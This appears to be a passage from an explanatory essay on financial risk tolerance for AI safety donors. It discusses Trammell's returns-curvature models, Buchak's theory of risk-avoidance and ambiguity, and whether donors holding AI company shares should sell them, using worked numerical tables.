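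One of Trammell's models, which is close to the question of AI safety, assumes that each unit of spending cuts existential risk by the same proportion, as in the removable part of Jones's risk function. Curvature then equals the natural logarithm of the factor by which spending has already cut the risk. It is almost zero when spending has barely reduced the risk, 0.7 when spending has halved it, and 2.3 when spending has cut it to a tenth. A field should therefore be willing to take nearly fair bets while it has achieved little, and should protect its money once it has greatly reduced the risk.

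Replies to Trammell focused on the range of projects a donor can fund, which was the Open Philanthropy staff member's reason for expecting less curvature across a broad cause. Trammell's own model has a series of equally important projects whose existing funding rises steadily from zero across the series. If a donor always supports the least funded ones, the curvature for the whole series is half that for a single project, so logarithmic returns within projects become square-root returns overall. Donors can move money among several kinds of AI safety work, but if all of these need the same scarce researchers, the curvature falls by less.

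The staff member also thought that long-run correlation mattered less than Trammell suggested. An endowment that earns and spends 7% a year will have spent about 75% of its original assets within 20 years, so only a quarter stays invested through decades of changes in the world economy.

In the discussion of *Against much financial risk tolerance*, a more hostile critic concluded that Trammell's arguments favour more risk than typical investors take. The critic thought returns to charity diminish much more slowly than returns to personal consumption and are less closely tied to the stock market. They also noted that US government bonds lost about 13% in 2022, so a conventional portfolio would not have avoided that year's losses. Trammell replied that he was opposing the very high risk tolerance common in effective altruism. He tentatively concludes that donors should take about as much financial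 risk as other foundations, which is only slightly more than individuals take.

That conclusion has exceptions. A small donor has good reason to take a risk that is unrelated to other donors' wealth. Founding a company may offer better than fair odds, because most founders demand compensation for having all their wealth in one firm. But such companies tend to fall with the market, so donors who don't own one should invest especially cautiously to balance those who do. Trammell also thinks donors have a reason to hold more stocks if they expect AI to transform the economy and market prices don't reflect this.

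### Whether caution can be a moral attitude

A donor might also avoid gambles for reasons unrelated to the return curve. In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, Buchak (2023) distinguishes two reasons for preferring a safe amount of money to a gamble with the same average payout. One is that each extra dollar does less good than the last. The other, *risk-avoidance*, is caring more about how good the worse outcomes are.

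In her theory, a gamble is worth its worst outcome plus a weighted sum of the possible improvements on it. A risk-avoidant person gives each improvement a weight lower than its probability, for example the probability squared. Suppose $2 billion does 2 units of good for certain, but the funder can instead gamble it for a one-in-five chance of doing 10 units and otherwise do none. Both options are worth 2 units to someone who maximises expected value. Someone who squares probabilities values the gamble at 0.2² × 10 = 0.4 units and keeps the money, even though returns are constant.

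Risk-avoidance makes no difference to the choice when the only possible outcomes are success and failure. A person who squares a 20% chance and a 10% chance of success gets 4% and 1%, and still prefers the first. So if gambling for a threshold gives the better chance of success, a risk-avoiding funder would still prefer to gamble. Risk-avoidance matters once people distinguish degrees of success or failure, as anyone does who thinks partial safety has value or that some failures are worse than extinction.

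Buchak applies the theory to someone who has $200 to divide between two charities. Each $100 does either 1 or 2 units of good, depending on which charity it goes to and whether that charity is effective. If the two are equally likely to be effective, every way of dividing the money has the same expected value. The table uses the squaring rule and a 50% chance that each charity is effective.

| How the donor gives $200 | Value to a risk-avoidant donor |
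|---|---|
| All to one charity | 2.5 |
| Half to each, independent chances | 2.625 |
| Half to each, exactly one effective | 3 |

Diversifying can thus be reasonable even if returns don't diminish. But if everyone else is giving to one of two charities, the best hedge may be to give everything to the other. A donor who applies this reasoning to investments should also consider what other donors own.

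Funders betting on AI also rarely know the odds. Buchak treats this *ambiguity* separately from risk-avoidance, and one theory she uses gives weight to both the lowest and the highest plausible estimate. Suppose a bet's chance of reaching the threshold is between 10% and 30%. A funder who gives the lower figure three-quarters of the weight values the bet like a known 15% chance, below the midpoint of 20%. Unlike risk-avoidance, this attitude to ambiguity can change the funder's choice even when the only outcomes are success and failure.

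### Holding or selling shares in AI companies

Employees and founders of AI companies who keep pledged shares they are free to sell are already gambling their donations on one company. This is an unusually risky bet. The finance researcher Hendrik Bessembinder studied about 26,000 US stocks since 1926 and found that most returned less over their lifetimes than one-month government bills. About 4% of them accounted for the market's entire net gain. AI shares can also fall together, as in July 2026, when semiconductor and AI hardware companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value.

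In the example below, donors who fund AI safety hold all their money in the same AI shares. The shares are equally likely to triple or to fall to a quarter of their price, so they gain 63% on average. The two middle columns give the expected value of $1 to a small donor who either holds or sells while everyone else holds, relative to $1 spent at today's marginal value. The last column gives the best fraction of all donors' money to keep invested, without borrowing.

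| Returns to safety spending | Hold | Sell | Best share to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.63 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Curvature of 0.38 | 1.20 | 1.18 | 100% |
| Square root | 1.12 | 1.29 | 83% |
| Logarithmic | 1.00 | 2.17 | 42% |

If returns to spending are logarithmic, selling the shares is more than twice as good as holding them, even though their average return is high. This is because a dollar in cash is worth four times as much after a crash that has made every other donor poor. The advantage of selling shrinks as more donors sell, and disappears once only 42% of the money remains in the shares.

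A larger possible gain strengthens the case for holding only if returns diminish more slowly than logarithmically. Under logarithmic returns, selling is still worth about twice as much as holding even if the shares might rise twentyfold instead of threefold. Under square-root returns, the same change makes holding worth more than twice as much as selling.

The calculation assumes that a given level of spending is equally effective whether AI shares rise or fall. Trammell thinks this could be wrong in either direction, because a boom might mean that AI is quickly becoming dangerous or that it is under control and producing wealth. In the logarithmic case with a threefold rise, holding is better only if, at the same level of spending, money is more than 4.5 times as valuable in the boom as in the crash. People who urge employees to sell early expect money to be less valuable in a boom, since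 there would probably be less time for safety work. They add that opponents of AI regulation own similar assets, so political influence would become more expensive as donors became richer.

On the threshold view, the decision depends on whether the donors already have enough money to succeed. If success costs $10 billion and they own $4 billion of these shares, holding gives them a 50% chance of having $12 billion, which would be enough, while selling leaves them short. If they own $12 billion, selling secures success, so they have no reason to risk it by holding. At $100,000 per person-year, Dearnaley's range for the threshold is $1.8 billion to $27 billion, below even the lower of Stein-Perlman's two figures for the money available, $40 billion. If those figures are even roughly right, someone who believes in a threshold has a reason to sell enough shares to secure the required sum.

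A donor who sells Anthropic shares can invest the money elsewhere instead of giving it away immediately. Switching to chip makers' shares would remove the risk of Anthropic failing, but leave most of the risk of a general fall in AI stocks. Bonds or cash would protect against both, but the donor would miss a boom. This protection is most valuable to donors who can sell while most other donors' shares are still locked up.
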